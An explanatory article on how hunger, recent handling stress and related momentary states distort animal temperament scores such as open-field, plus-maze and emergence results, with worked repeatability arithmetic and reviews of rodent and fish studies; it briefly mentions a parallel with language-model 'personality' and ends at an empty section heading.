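# Hunger, stress and time of day in animal temperament scores, and the parallel problem in language model conversations

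## What a temperament score is and how momentary state enters it

Animal temperament is the set of lasting differences between individual animals in how they respond to a challenge, such as a new place, a strange object or a predator. Biologists, animal breeders and pharmacologists measure it with short standard tests and use the resulting temperament score to describe a mouse as anxious or a fish as bold. The score also depends on the animal's condition at the time, including whether it had eaten, whether someone had just lifted it out of its cage, and whether the test fell within its usual waking hours. Measuring the "personality" of language models, the programs behind chatbots, poses a similar problem because a model's answers change with what came earlier in the conversation.

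MacKay and Haskell (2015), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, searched four decades of literature and found that researchers use "temperament", "personality" and "behavioural syndrome" almost interchangeably, though "temperament" is the usual word in agriculture and veterinary science. They also point out that there is "no unit of fear". A researcher records seconds, centimetres or attacks, and then interprets them.

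### Three tests and their numbers

In the open-field test, a researcher puts an animal in an empty walled arena and tracks its movement with a camera. In *Exploring Refinement Strategies for Single Housing of Male C57BL/6JRj Mice*, each mouse spent ten minutes in a box 60 cm square with walls 40 cm high. The researchers took total distance travelled as a sign of exploration and general activity, and time in the central 40 by 40 cm as a sign of anxiety. Mice generally avoid the middle of an open space, so more time there counts as less anxiety. The setup varies between laboratories. In *A Synthetic Formula Amino Acid Diet Leads to Microbiome Dysbiosis*, the mice had a chamber only 27 cm across and started in the centre instead of a corner, and the researchers did all their testing between eight in the morning and noon.

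The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two open arms and two walled ones. *Autoimmune and neuropsychiatric phenotypes in a Mecp2 transgenic mouse model* describes a version with arms 50 cm long, standing about 70 cm above the ground. The mouse starts at the center and has five minutes to explore. Less time on the open arms counts as more anxiety. The review *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* explains that the maze creates a conflict between curiosity and avoidance, and that drugs which reduce or provoke anxiety shift the mouse's behavior in the expected direction. These drug effects are decent evidence that the score has something to do with anxiety, but also evidence that a temporary chemical state can change the score, which makes it harder to treat the score as a lasting trait of the mouse.

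An emergence test times how long an animal takes to leave a shelter, and a short time counts as boldness. The guppies in *Does inbreeding affect personality traits?* were placed in a dark plastic box inside an aquarium. Each male had five minutes to settle, then the experimenter removed the door and timed him until his whole body was out. Fourteen fish did not come out within the next five minutes and got the maximum score of 300 seconds. The measure can become unusable if too many animals reach the maximum. *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes* reports that young cod given the same five minutes stayed in the shelter in 95 of 158 trials, so the researchers dropped the exit times from their analysis.

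*Associations of genetic polymorphisms with boldness, stress response, and route efficiency* describes the same test in pigeons, with a cardboard box as the shelter. The box opened onto a passage with a small pile of grain at the far end. The researchers fed the birds only after each day's testing, so every pigeon was tested before its daily meal. A quick exit might reflect boldness or appetite, and the exit time alone doesn't show which.

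### Trait and state

A trait here is the part of behaviour that differs lastingly between individuals. A state is an individual's changeable condition at the time of the test. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, apply this distinction to anxiety. Trait anxiety is an individual's basal level, which does not vary from moment to moment, while state anxiety is what the individual experiences at a particular time. An animal high in trait anxiety will probably also become more anxious in a threatening situation, so its state depends partly on the trait and partly on the situation.

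Researchers disagree about whether the standard tests measure a momentary state or a lasting trait. The mouse study *The Unexpected Effects of Beneficial and Adverse Social Experiences during Adolescence* used the plus maze and the open field to test state anxiety, and a different procedure, in which the animal explores without any threat present, to test trait anxiety. Other researchers treat a single score from a standard test as a measure of the animal's lasting disposition. The review *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* calls this the "individual gambit", meaning that researchers without repeated measurements assume that differences between single scores reflect lasting differences between individuals. The assumption may be right, but researchers can't check it with only one score per animal.

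Even with repeated scores, the line between trait and state depends on the period being considered. *Assessing short- and long-term repeatability and stability of personality* reports on captive female zebra finches tested in two sessions seven months apart, which is up to a quarter of a finch's life expectancy. Exploration and struggling rate were both consistent over the short term, but only exploration was still consistent over the seven months. Struggling rate is therefore a trait for someone predicting a finch's behaviour soon after the first test, but it behaves more like a slow state in a study across seasons. Roelofs and colleagues add that traits can also drift gradually under the influence of the environment. The claim "this bird is bold" is incomplete until the researcher names the period, and the right period depends on the animal's lifespan, since one that suits an elephant seal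 would be too long for a cricket that lives a few weeks.

### The score as a sum

The simplest way to think about a single score is as four quantities added together:

**score = population mean + individual's trait + state effect + error**

The trait term is the individual's lasting deviation from the population mean. The state effect is the amount that hunger, recent stress or time of day adds to or subtracts from the score on that occasion, and the error covers everything else, such as a tracking fault or a noise in the corridor. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, give the standard statistical version, which has only a mean, a deviation for each individual and a residual that changes with each observation. The state effect is part of that residual unless someone records the state, which can then enter the model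 as a covariate, a measured variable with its own coefficient.

In a population with a mean score of 100, where higher means bolder, a bold animal might have a trait of +10 and a shy one a trait of −10. Hunger adds 25 points, because a hungry animal ventures out for food. Ignoring error, the bold animal scores 110 if it has just eaten, and the shy animal scores 100 − 10 + 25 = 115 if it is hungry, so the shy animal appears bolder. The order would be correct if both animals were in the same state, with scores of 110 and 90 when fed or 135 and 115 when hungry.

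The same example shows how much of the spread in a whole data set can come from state. Suppose half the population is at +10 and half at −10, so that the trait variance is 100, and each animal is hungry at a random half of its tests. Nakagawa and colleagues give the variance due to a covariate as its coefficient squared times its variance. Hunger, coded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25, so it contributes 25² × 0.25, or about 156. Hunger therefore accounts for more of the variance in scores than temperament does, and measurement error would add further variance.

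Repeatability, written R, puts this balance into one figure. It is the among-individual variance (the variance of individuals' average scores around the population average) divided by the total variance. If states come and go at random between tests, the among-individual variance is simply the trait variance, and

**R = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)**

R ranges from 0, where individuals do not differ consistently, to 1, where individuals differ and each always gets the same score. It is also the expected correlation between two scores of the same individual. The remainder, 1 − R, is harder to interpret. Nakagawa and colleagues note that for an unchanging object, such as a screw, 1 − R is purely measurement error, but for a living thing it also includes real changes within the individual.

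Suppose the variances are 0.4 for trait, 0.3 for state and 0.3 for error, which add up to 1. R is then 0.4, which is also the reliability of one score, the share of its variance that comes from the trait. The correlation between one score and the trait is the square root of this, about 0.63. If all the terms follow a normal distribution, a single test puts two randomly chosen animals in the right order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the state variance, R would rise to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Statisticians call R an adjusted repeatability when they have removed a named influence in this way.

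### What real animals show

A repeatability of 0.4 is close to the average for animal behaviour. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, collected 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species and found a mean of 0.37, which has become the field's usual benchmark. Carslake, Occhiuto and colleagues (2022), in *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors*, for example, used it to judge records from 48 dairy calves at an automatic milk feeder. Feeding rate (0.50) and number of meals (0.42) were above the average, and meal size (0.03) was far below it. The low figure for meal size probably has more to do with the feeder's limit of two litres per feed than with the calves' changing states. Most meals were close to that limit, so the calves had little room to differ. Repeatability can be low because individuals vary a great deal from day to day, or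 because they are all much alike.

The benchmark fits temperament tests less well than its popularity suggests. Of the 759 estimates, 475 concern courtship and mate preference, and only seven concern exploratory behaviour, all from great tits and chaffinches. Bell and colleagues also left out domesticated and zoo animals. Single studies can give values far from 0.37. In *Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging*, 36 fish took an emergence test twice, at least two days apart, and their times correlated at 0.71. R also describes a population rather than individual animals, so a population with a fairly high R can include both very consistent and very inconsistent animals.

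Bell and colleagues found higher repeatability (R) when researchers retested animals within a year than after a longer gap, but only when they excluded two unusually large studies. They had expected this partly because two tests close together are likely to catch the animal in a similar state, and hunger is their first example. Scores taken close together then tend to deviate in the same direction. This autocorrelation raises R.

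### Three kinds of harm

**State can shift every score.** If a whole batch of animals is hungry and hunger affects each animal equally, all the scores in the example rise by 25 and their order stays the same. Comparing that batch with a fed one, or with figures from another laboratory, is then misleading. Previous testing can also shift scores. The review *Measuring Anxiety-Like Behaviors in Rodent Models of Traumatic Brain Injury* attributes to Hall the finding that rats move around less in the open field with each further exposure. If the analyst ignores a shift between sessions, it counts as variation within individuals and lowers R. Bell and colleagues point out that behaviour can still be repeatable despite such a shift if the differences between individuals are large in comparison.

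**State can add noise to each score.** If some animals are hungry on Monday and others on Thursday, their ranking changes between the two days. Two tests of exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.4 and unrelated noise, would correlate at only 0.4. In *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety*, Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues (2025) think a similar problem affects ordinary anxiety testing. They gave rats and mice the plus maze, the open field and a light-dark test (a box with a lit and a dark part) three times each. Single scores from different tests correlated weakly, and the plus maze, the most widely used of the three, was the least repeatable. Weak correlations could also mean that the tests measure different things, but these correlations grew stronger when the researchers combined several measures and averaged over the repeats, as should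 happen if noise had obscured a shared trait.

**State can differ lastingly between animals and pass for a trait.** If the dominant animals in a group always eat first, the same few animals will be hungry at every test, and the effect of their hunger will become part of the among-individual variance. If all the state variance in the earlier example were of this kind, R would be (0.4 + 0.3)/1, or 0.7. The test would look much better than before but would measure temperament no better. Some biologists call this increase in R pseudo-repeatability. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, objects to treating it as a statistical bias, since R is a share of variance and does not identify the cause of that variance. That seems right, but it also means that a high R does not show which animals are bold. Retesting the group a week later would not separate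 boldness from hunger, because the same animals would still be hungry.

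## How much hunger changes the score

Experimenters have compared hungry and well-fed rats in exploration tests since the 1920s, and for decades they disagreed about which group explores more. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests, such as how complicated the maze is, how many times the animal has seen it, and whether it contains food.

### Hungry rats in arenas and mazes

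Calvin Hall devised the open-field test in the early 1930s to measure timidity, which he scored by how much a rat defecated (Walsh and Cummins, 1976, *The Open-Field Test*). Each rat spent two minutes a day in a brightly lit circular arena about 1.2 m across. The review *The open field as a paradigm to measure the effects of drugs* reports that Hall tested some rats after 24 or 48 hours without food, and that they walked more when deprived. The arena evidently contained food, since he also recorded which rats ate. He called the ones that did not eat "emotional", and they entered the centre less and defecated more than the others. Hall had reason to deprive the rats, because refusing food only suggests fear if the rat is hungry. But the extra walking could have been a search for food.

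Later experimenters used mazes. In *Exploratory Behavior in a Complex Maze, Under Conditions of Satiation and Deprivation*, a 1958 master's thesis at Michigan State University, Allen found published studies supporting every possible answer about how hunger affects exploration. In a classroom demonstration in the 1920s, Dashiell's hungry rats explored more than sated ones. Montgomery reported in 1953 that hungry rats explored less. Allen's account mentions no food in either maze, so food in the maze is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

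Montgomery gave his rats ten minutes a day in a simple Y-shaped maze with arms two feet long. Exploration followed a similar curve in hungry and sated rats, but the sated rats explored 1.32 times as much. He concluded that exploration is a separate basic drive, which weakens when another drive, such as hunger, is present. Allen thought this only restated the finding "with that somewhat mystical word 'drive' thrown in".

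Adlerstein and Fehrer then used a complex maze and found a large effect in the same direction as Dashiell's. They tested two groups of rats in three phases of three days each. In the first, only one group was hungry, and it explored 75% more of the maze than the other. In the second, both groups had plenty of food and the difference disappeared. In the third, only the other group was hungry, and it explored 53% more. This is good evidence that hunger caused the difference, because each group explored more than the other only when it was the hungry one.

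They explained the conflict with Montgomery by proposing that hunger makes a rat more responsive to anything new. A hungry rat would then move readily between places in a maze with many separate new ones, but would find little to draw it in a plain Y. An experiment by Campbell and Sheffield, which Allen also describes, fits this idea fairly well. Rats without food in a featureless cage became only slightly more active, but their activity rose much more when the experimenters changed the sounds and lights around them. However, the idea doesn't explain why Montgomery's hungry rats explored less, and Thompson found no difference between sated and deprived rats.

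In Allen's own experiment, the effect of hunger on exploration reversed after the first day. The rats ran once a day in a maze of 39 short segments. On the first day, the sated rats took only about half as long as the hungry ones to explore a third of the maze. On later days the hungry rats explored more. Allen admitted that the experiment was loose. The analysis covered only the two largest groups, of 10 and 11 rats, and for the first sixteen days the sated rats' trials lasted just 50 seconds, about half as long as the hungry rats' trials. Still, the reversal complicates temperament studies that test each animal once, because a single test is always a first exposure.

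Walking is also an ambiguous measure on a first exposure. Walsh and Cummins describe a study in which Whimbey and Denenberg gave rats a long series of tests and looked for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between scores. Walking in the open field was associated with exploration throughout, but the more emotional rats walked more on the first day and less on later days. A hungry rat that covers less ground in its first test could therefore be less curious or less agitated.

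### How long the animal has gone without food

"Hungry" can mean anything from having missed a meal to starving, and activity does not rise steadily between the two. Campbell, Smith and colleagues (1966), in *Species Differences in Activity During Hunger and Thirst*, measured movement in several species from the start of food deprivation until the deprived animals died. Newly hatched chickens became clearly more active. Guinea pigs and hamsters became more active at first and then less so. Two researchers could therefore correctly report opposite effects of hunger in hamsters if one tested them early in the deprivation and the other tested them late.

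The comparison group needs the same care, because feeding a deprived animal just before a test has its own effect on the score and doesn't return the animal to normal. In a study by Finger that Allen summarises, rats went without food for 24 or 72 hours and then had as much as they wanted. During their first day of free feeding, the rats deprived for 24 hours were only 57% as active as rats that had never been deprived, and those deprived for 72 hours were only 17.6% as active. Finger called this "satiation shock".

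### Two predictions about a well-fed animal

Biologists who study wild animals ask whether a well-fed animal *should* take fewer risks, and two theories make opposite predictions. The asset-protection principle predicts that it should, because an animal in good condition can expect more future offspring and so has more to lose by dying. The state-dependent safety hypothesis predicts that a well-fed animal will take more risks, because being stronger or quicker makes the same situation less dangerous.

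A little arithmetic shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose an animal expects to leave V offspring if it stays in its shelter. If it goes out to feed, it dies with probability p, and if it survives, the food adds g to its expected offspring. Going out pays if

**(1 − p) × (V + g) > V**

Suppose every animal that goes out has a 2% chance of dying. A well-fed animal with V = 10 and g = 0.1 expects 0.98 × 10.1, or about 9.9, if it goes out and 10 if it stays, so it should stay. A hungry animal with V = 4 and g = 0.5 expects 0.98 × 4.5, or about 4.4, if it goes out and 4 if it stays, so it should go. This is asset protection, strengthened by the greater value of food to the hungry animal. Now suppose that good condition lowers the risk to 0.5% and poor condition raises it to 15%. The well-fed animal then expects about 10.05 from going out and the hungry one about 3.8, so the well-fed animal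 should go and the hungry one should stay. Which prediction applies depends on how much condition changes the danger, and that can't be determined from theory alone.

### What the pooled experiments show

Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2021), in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, tested these predictions with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results from many experiments. They preregistered it, putting their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting the data. They screened 5,453 records and kept 126 studies, which gave 1,297 effect sizes. In each study, the experimenters changed the amount or quality of some animals' food and then measured behaviour towards predators, new objects or new places.

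Their exclusions matter as much for temperament testing. They excluded domesticated animals and laboratory breeds because they wanted responses that natural selection had shaped, so the results don't cover the standard laboratory mice and rats used in open-field tests. They also excluded experiments that tested the same individuals both hungry and fed, so the results describe differences between group averages and cannot show whether hunger changes the ranking of individuals.

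To combine seconds, centimetres and pellets eaten, Moran and colleagues used the log response ratio, written lnRR:

**lnRR = ln(mean of poorly fed group / mean of well-fed group)**

Suppose poorly fed fish spend 63 seconds in the open and well-fed fish spend 50. The ratio is 1.26, and its natural logarithm, lnRR, is 0.23. An lnRR of zero would mean no difference. For measures where a low number means more risk, such as the time taken to leave a shelter, the researchers reversed the sign so that a positive value always means the poorly fed animals took more risk. If the poorly fed fish come out after 50 seconds and the well-fed fish after 63, lnRR is −0.23 before the reversal and +0.23 after it.

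Poorly fed animals took 26% more risks on average (lnRR 0.23). The published 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, is 15% to 38%, which corresponds to the model that ignores how closely the species are related. The model that accounts for relatedness gives the same average but a wider interval, about 9% to 46% (lnRR 0.09 to 0.38).

The effect of hunger varies widely between experiments. Moran and colleagues give a prediction interval, the range in which 95% of new effects should fall, of −0.90 to 1.36. At those limits, hunger might cut a measure of risk-taking by 59% in one experiment and almost quadruple it in another. If the effects follow a normal distribution, roughly a third go in the opposite direction to the average. It is reasonable to bet that hungry animals will take more risks in a new experiment, but the average effect is a poor basis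 for correcting a particular animal's score.

The 26% is also a percentage of the group mean, so it doesn't measure how much individuals differ. In a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50 between animals, a rise of 26 points is about half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is only 10, the same rise is larger than almost any difference in temperament. Researchers need the spread of scores in their own test to judge how large the effect of hunger is compared with the differences between animals.

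### The effect depends on what the experimenter measures

Moran and colleagues sorted the effects by the situation and the behaviour measured. These are the main categories, with each lnRR converted to a percentage:

| What the experimenters measured | Studies | lnRR (95% interval) | Difference in poorly fed animals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feeding under predation risk | 14 | 0.75 (0.53 to 0.97) | +112% |
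| Shoaling in a new place | 5 | 0.37 (0.06 to 0.67) | +45% |
| Feeding in a new place | 37 | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.52) | +43% |
| Use of a refuge in a new place | 16 | 0.23 (0.03 to 0.42) | +26% |
| Light-dark test | 6 | 0.21 (−0.11 to 0.52) | +23% |
| Response to a predator | 34 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) | +21% |
| Response to a new object | 11 | 0.19 (−0.04 to 0.41) | +21% |
| Exploration of a new place | 33 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.28) | +12% |
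| Activity in a new place | 46 | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | +9% |
| Emergence from a refuge | 7 | 0.03 (−0.23 to 0.30) | +3% |

Activity and exploration in a new place are the measures closest to an open-field score. The effects of hunger on them are small, with intervals that include zero, and the estimates come from a good number of studies, so a large average effect is unlikely. The estimate for emergence from a refuge is almost exactly zero, but it comes from only seven studies, and the interval runs from about 21% less risk-taking to 35% more. There is too little data to conclude that hunger doesn't affect emergence times.

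Moran and colleagues expected poorly fed animals to be more cautious around predators, as state-dependent safety predicts, but found them less cautious. They hadn't expected a clear overall effect either. The direction of the result is more convincing because they weren't looking to confirm it, but it doesn't establish asset protection as the cause. In the arithmetic above, a hungry animal might go out because it has little to lose (a small V) or because food is worth a lot to it (a large g), and the researchers accept that their data fit both.

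The contexts in their table explain only about 9% of the variation among effects. Knowing that a test measures feeding under predation is a better guide than the overall average, but most of the reasons experiments differ remain unknown.

Hunger can also change how much animals differ from one another. When experimenters measured feeding in new places, the poorly fed groups varied about 15% less relative to their mean. One likely reason is that most hungry animals eat when they can, whatever their temperament. In refuge use, however, the poorly fed groups varied about 20% more relative to their mean. Moran and colleagues could not tell whether these changes came from lasting differences between individuals or from each individual's own inconsistency, so neither figure can be converted into a change in repeatability.

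### Adults, laboratory animals and missing results

Many temperament studies use adult laboratory animals, for which the evidence is weaker. When experimenters changed the diet of adults, lnRR was 0.12 (interval −0.06 to 0.30), compared with 0.30 (0.14 to 0.46) for juveniles. It was 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.30) for animals reared in a laboratory and 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) for animals reared in the wild. The laboratory-reared group included animals such as wild fish species raised in tanks, but not laboratory breeds, which had already been excluded.

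These intervals include zero, but also effects as large as the overall average. They overlap with the intervals for juveniles and wild-reared animals, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Moran and colleagues think wild-reared animals may be more sensitive to a change in diet, or may have learned from experience to respond more strongly to predators. Either would make it risky to apply a hunger correction from a field study to a laboratory colony.

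In this literature, "poorly fed" often refers to an animal's long-term or early diet rather than its current hunger. Some experimenters restricted protein for weeks, and some manipulated the diet of young animals and tested them as adults. Complete deprivation of food, the treatment most like the rat experiments, gave an lnRR of 0.19 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.41. The length of the treatment, as a share of the species' maximum lifespan, made almost no difference. These numbers give only limited guidance on how a late feeding affects an animal's score, because long-term condition and momentary appetite are different states.

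The average may also be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for clear results to be published more often than unclear ones. Moran and colleagues wrote to 72 authors for missing data, which let them see some of what the papers had left out. lnRR was 0.24 when all the figures needed for an effect size were in print, but 0.10, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35, when every figure had to come from the authors. Effects also shrank slightly in later years, though that trend was uncertain. None of this is decisive, and the group with no published figures contains only 13 studies. But both patterns suggest that the average is too high, and Moran and colleagues themselves say that the effect "may be somewhat overstated".

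### An emergence experiment run twice

The effect of hunger can change when the same experiment is repeated. In *Unreplicable state‐dependent effects on start‐box emergence latency in wild‐origin sticklebacks*, Näslund (2021) restricted the food of three-spined and nine-spined sticklebacks, fed them up again, and timed how long they took to leave a start box. Other fish received a high ration throughout. He ran the experiment in 2012 and tried to replicate it exactly in 2013.

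In 2012 the fish on the constant high ration took longer to come out than the fish whose food had been restricted, as asset protection predicts, but in 2013 the high-ration fish came out sooner, as state-dependent safety predicts. The effect of feeding had statistical support in both years. With only one year's data, Näslund would have had a respectable result in favour of one theory and no reason to doubt it.

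He suggests several explanations. The fish were wild-caught, so the source populations may have changed between the two years, or the fish may have had different experiences before capture. The test may also be sensitive to small, unnoticed changes in procedure. Emergence was generally faster in 2013, which fits either explanation. Since the restricted fish had eaten well again before testing, a longer-lasting effect of food restriction is a more likely cause than hunger during the test. An average near zero for emergence could therefore come from tests in which feeding has no effect, or from strong effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

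### Appetite and willingness to explore

The largest effects in the meta-analysis come from tests in which the animal could eat, and a hungry animal eats more almost anywhere. Suppose well-fed fish eat 10 pellets in their home tank and 5 when they can see a predator, while hungry fish eat 20 and 10. With the predator in view, the hungry fish eat twice as much as the well-fed fish, which gives an lnRR of 0.69, close to the 0.75 that Moran and colleagues found for feeding under predation. But both groups eat half as much when they can see the predator, so hunger has not changed how they react to it.

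The home-tank figures let us separate appetite from risk-taking. Subtracting the lnRR at home from the lnRR near the predator gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 in this example. If the hungry fish had eaten 16 pellets near the predator, the difference would have been ln(16/5) − ln(20/10), or about 0.47, which would reflect a weaker response to danger. This distinction matters a great deal for a temperament score, though it may not matter to an ecologist, since a fish that feeds in front of a predator is in danger whatever its reason.

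Appetite for food in the test probably isn't the whole explanation. Poorly fed animals also took more risk when the measure was shoaling, refuge use or the response to a predator, and Adlerstein and Fehrer's hungry rats explored more of a complex maze. The claim that hunger raises exploration is most believable when there is a lot to investigate and the animal has been there before. The evidence is weak for adult laboratory animals on their first visit to an empty arena, where the average effect is probably small and could go either way. A score based on food eaten or the time taken to reach food will almost inevitably rise with hunger, so the rise is weak evidence about exploration.

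Removing the food makes a score easier to interpret, but hunger can still affect it. Even without grain at the end of the passage, the hungry pigeons in the emergence test might have left their box early to look for food. To find out, the experimenter would have to test both hungry and fed birds, with and without grain. If hunger speeds the exit only when there is grain, it affects the bird's interest in that food. If hunger speeds the exit equally in both cases, it has made the bird more willing to leave the box, perhaps to search for food elsewhere.

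## How much handling and recent stress change the score

Most temperament tests begin with someone catching the animal. Laboratory workers usually lift a mouse by the base of its tail, and mice usually handled this way tend to look more anxious on the elevated plus maze than mice usually carried in a plastic tunnel. The difference can exceed half a standard deviation. It is less consistent in the open field test, though, and a large recent experiment found no clear pattern favouring either method.

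### From capture to score

Within seconds of capture, a mouse's heart beats faster and the mouse runs, freezes or struggles. More slowly, its brain signals the adrenal glands to release corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. Corticosterone takes a few minutes to rise in the blood and can take an hour or more to return to baseline, which varies with the time of day. During a test, an alarmed mouse tends to avoid exposed areas, so it scores as more anxious.

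The five-minute plus-maze test starts as soon as the mouse is in the maze. Lifting the mouse in can affect the score through the fast stress reaction, but most of the corticosterone it triggers arrives too late to matter much. If corticosterone is already high at the start, something earlier probably raised it, such as an injection or a cage change.

Studies of handling often mix three influences on the score. A mouse may be alarmed because someone chased it around the cage a minute ago. It may have learned, over two weeks of tail lifts, to fear an approaching hand. Or it may be in a lasting state of stress that would lower its score even if nobody had touched it that day. In most of the experiments below, handlers carried each mouse to the test by its usual method, so its score reflects both its handling history and the lift just before the test.

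### Tail, tunnel and cupped hands

*Taming anxiety in laboratory mice* (Hurst and West, 2010) compared three ways of picking up a mouse. Handlers lifted it by the tail and rested it on a hand or sleeve, guided it into a clear tube and lifted the tube, or scooped it up and let it walk over their open gloved hands. Each mouse spent 60 seconds a day off the cage floor, in two lifts, for nine sessions.

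Tail-handled mice of all three strains were the least willing to approach the handler. On the plus maze they also made more "protected stretched attends", in which a mouse stretches towards an open arm from a sheltered part of the maze and then pulls back. Handling had a less consistent effect on open-arm entries. When Hurst and West averaged the two mice from each cage, the handling method affected entries in C57BL/6 and ICR mice, but not in BALB/c mice.

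The mice seemed to dislike being caught by the tail more than being restrained. Mice used to being picked up in a tunnel or cupped hands stayed willing to approach after a handler picked them up that way and then raised their hindquarters by the tail for ten seconds. They also stayed willing after being held by the scruff of the neck for ten seconds. Hurst and West suggest that mice have evolved to avoid capture because it usually means a predator.

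The approach measure has a problem, however, because mice like tunnels, and the tunnel-handled mice met a hand holding a tunnel while the others met only a hand. Henderson, Dani and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of tunnel handling persist after repeated restraint, injection and anaesthesia*, offered every mouse a hand without a tunnel. The two groups did not differ on the first day, but by the fifth day the tunnel-handled mice spent more time with the hand. This is better evidence that the mice had learned something about being handled.

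Gouveia and Hurst (2013), in *Reducing Mouse Anxiety during Handling*, tested whether tunnel handling works only if mice know the tunnel from their home cage. They gave ICR and C57BL/6 mice nine daily sessions of either tail lifts or handling with a tunnel shared between cages. The tunnel-handled mice entered the open arms of the maze more often and spent more time there, and a familiar home tunnel gave no further advantage on the maze. The differences looked larger in ICR mice, and tail handling increased stretched attends only in that strain.

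The published F statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of these effects. For two groups of equal size and N animals in total,

**difference in standard deviations ≈ 2 × √(F / N)**

With about 60 mice, the F of 9.9 for open-arm entries corresponds to a difference between handling methods of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the F of 4.9 for open-arm time corresponds to about 0.6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen tunnel-handled mouse has about a 66% chance of spending more time on the open arms than a tail-handled mouse of the same strain, compared with 50% if handling had no effect. That is a large distortion for a study of individual temperament, but it is smaller than the difference between the two strains, which was about 1.5 standard deviations among tunnel-handled mice. Handling is therefore more likely to confuse a comparison between individuals of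 one strain than a comparison between these two strains.

### Brief lifts and repeated restraint

Most laboratory mice get less than 60 seconds of handling a day. In *Improving the practicality of using non-aversive handling methods to reduce background stress*, Gouveia and Hurst (2019) tested shorter and less frequent handling. In one experiment they lifted C57BL/6 mice daily for five days and held them for 2, 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The length of the hold had no clear effect on how willing the mice were to approach, and even a two-second tail lift made them less willing. In the open field, tunnel-handled mice spent more time in the centre than tail-handled mice. But every mouse was released in the centre and the tunnel-handled mice were slower to leave it, so part of their apparent boldness may come from how they were put into the arena.

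In another experiment, half of the BALB/c mice had only a brief lift at each fortnightly cage clean, and the other half also had nine extra daily lifts before the fifth clean. On the plus maze, tunnel-handled and cupped mice entered the open arms more often than tail-handled mice, and the extra lifts made no detectable difference. But they also entered the closed arms more often, and total time on the open arms did not clearly differ between the methods. The tail-handled mice spent more time in the middle of the maze, stretching out and pulling back. A researcher who recorded only open-arm entries could mistake a general increase in movement for a loss of fear.

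Cupping gave less consistent results than the tunnel. After four fortnightly cleans, cupped mice approached the handler no more than tail-handled mice did, though the daily lifts made them much more willing to approach. *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing* reports that, in a test of interest in new scents, cupped and tunnel-handled mice explored the arena about equally, but cupped mice varied more from one another in their response to a new male's urine. If some mice get used to hands faster than others, differences in their scores will partly reflect that.

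Henderson and colleagues asked whether rougher treatment would cancel the benefit of tunnel handling. They handled 48 BALB/c mice for five days, then restrained two-thirds of them by the scruff on each of the next four days. They tested the mice in the plus maze a day after the last restraint. Tunnel-handled mice entered the open arms more often and spent more time there than tail-handled mice, whether or not they had been restrained. In the open field a day later, the tunnel-handled mice entered the centre more often, but the total time the two groups spent there did not clearly differ.

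### Few effects with weekly handling

Meyer, Gottschalk and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of evidence for a consistent differential impact*, handled mice by the tail or with a tunnel once a week for ten weeks, about as often as in routine care. They tested 112 mice of two strains, C57BL/6J and CD-1. In the open field, tunnel-handled C57BL/6J mice travelled farther but spent less time in the centre than tail-handled ones, while CD-1 mice showed no difference. In a light-dark box, tail-handled CD-1 mice spent more time in the light, which counts as less anxiety, while C57BL/6J mice showed no difference.

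The results in favour of tail handling are weak evidence that it calms mice. Their p-values were 0.028 and 0.036, and an experiment with this many measures will usually produce a few such values by chance. But the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that tail lifts make mice anxious.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that other researchers found stronger effects partly because they handled the mice more often or for longer. That may explain some of the disagreement, but Gouveia and Hurst found differences on the plus maze when they lifted the mice only once a fortnight. The choice of test is at least as plausible an explanation. Meyer and colleagues didn't use a plus maze, where the effect of handling is most consistent, and time in the centre of the open field had already given mixed results.

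The place of release may matter too. Gouveia and Hurst released their mice in the centre of the open field, while Meyer and colleagues released theirs by the wall. If a mouse that walks out of a tunnel stays longer near the release point, it will spend more time in the centre in the first set-up and less in the second. This would fit both results, though neither experiment tested it.

The tunnel may also have been less gentle in the 2025 experiment. It was not in the home cage, some mice would not go in at first, and moving two mice with it took about 40 seconds, compared with 10 by the tail. Finally, the researchers chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which gave them only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.6.

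Tail handling can evidently change a mouse's behaviour without a matching change in the stress hormone corticosterone, so the hormone is not a reliable check on whether a lift has affected a score. Meyer and colleagues took blood before a 15-minute confinement in a narrow tube, straight after it, and 75 minutes later. Corticosterone did not differ between tail-handled and tunnel-handled mice at any of these times. In a separate test, the researchers collected droppings eight hours after a 30-second lift, since traces of the hormone take about that long to appear there. In these samples, tunnel-handled C57BL/6J mice had higher levels than tail-handled ones.

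Ueno, Takahashi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of repetitive gentle handling of male C57BL/6NCrl mice*, suggest another reason why handling might change scores on the plus maze but not on other tests. Every day for three weeks, they lifted ten mice by the tail and let them rest in a hand for 30 seconds, while ten others did not get this handling. The handled mice later spent more time on the open arms, but the groups did not differ in the open field or a light-dark test. The researchers think the handled mice had simply got used to heights, and that handling with tunnels or cupped hands might work in the same way.

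This objection is not very convincing against Hurst and West, whose tail-handled mice also spent 30 seconds at a time on a hand or sleeve. But the experiment does help separate the effect of a mouse's handling history from that of its last lift. The experimenters moved all the mice by the tail during testing, so the difference on the plus maze must come from the earlier weeks. The experiment also suggests that tail lifts can be worse than a tunnel and still prepare mice for the maze better than no handling.

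### How long the effects last

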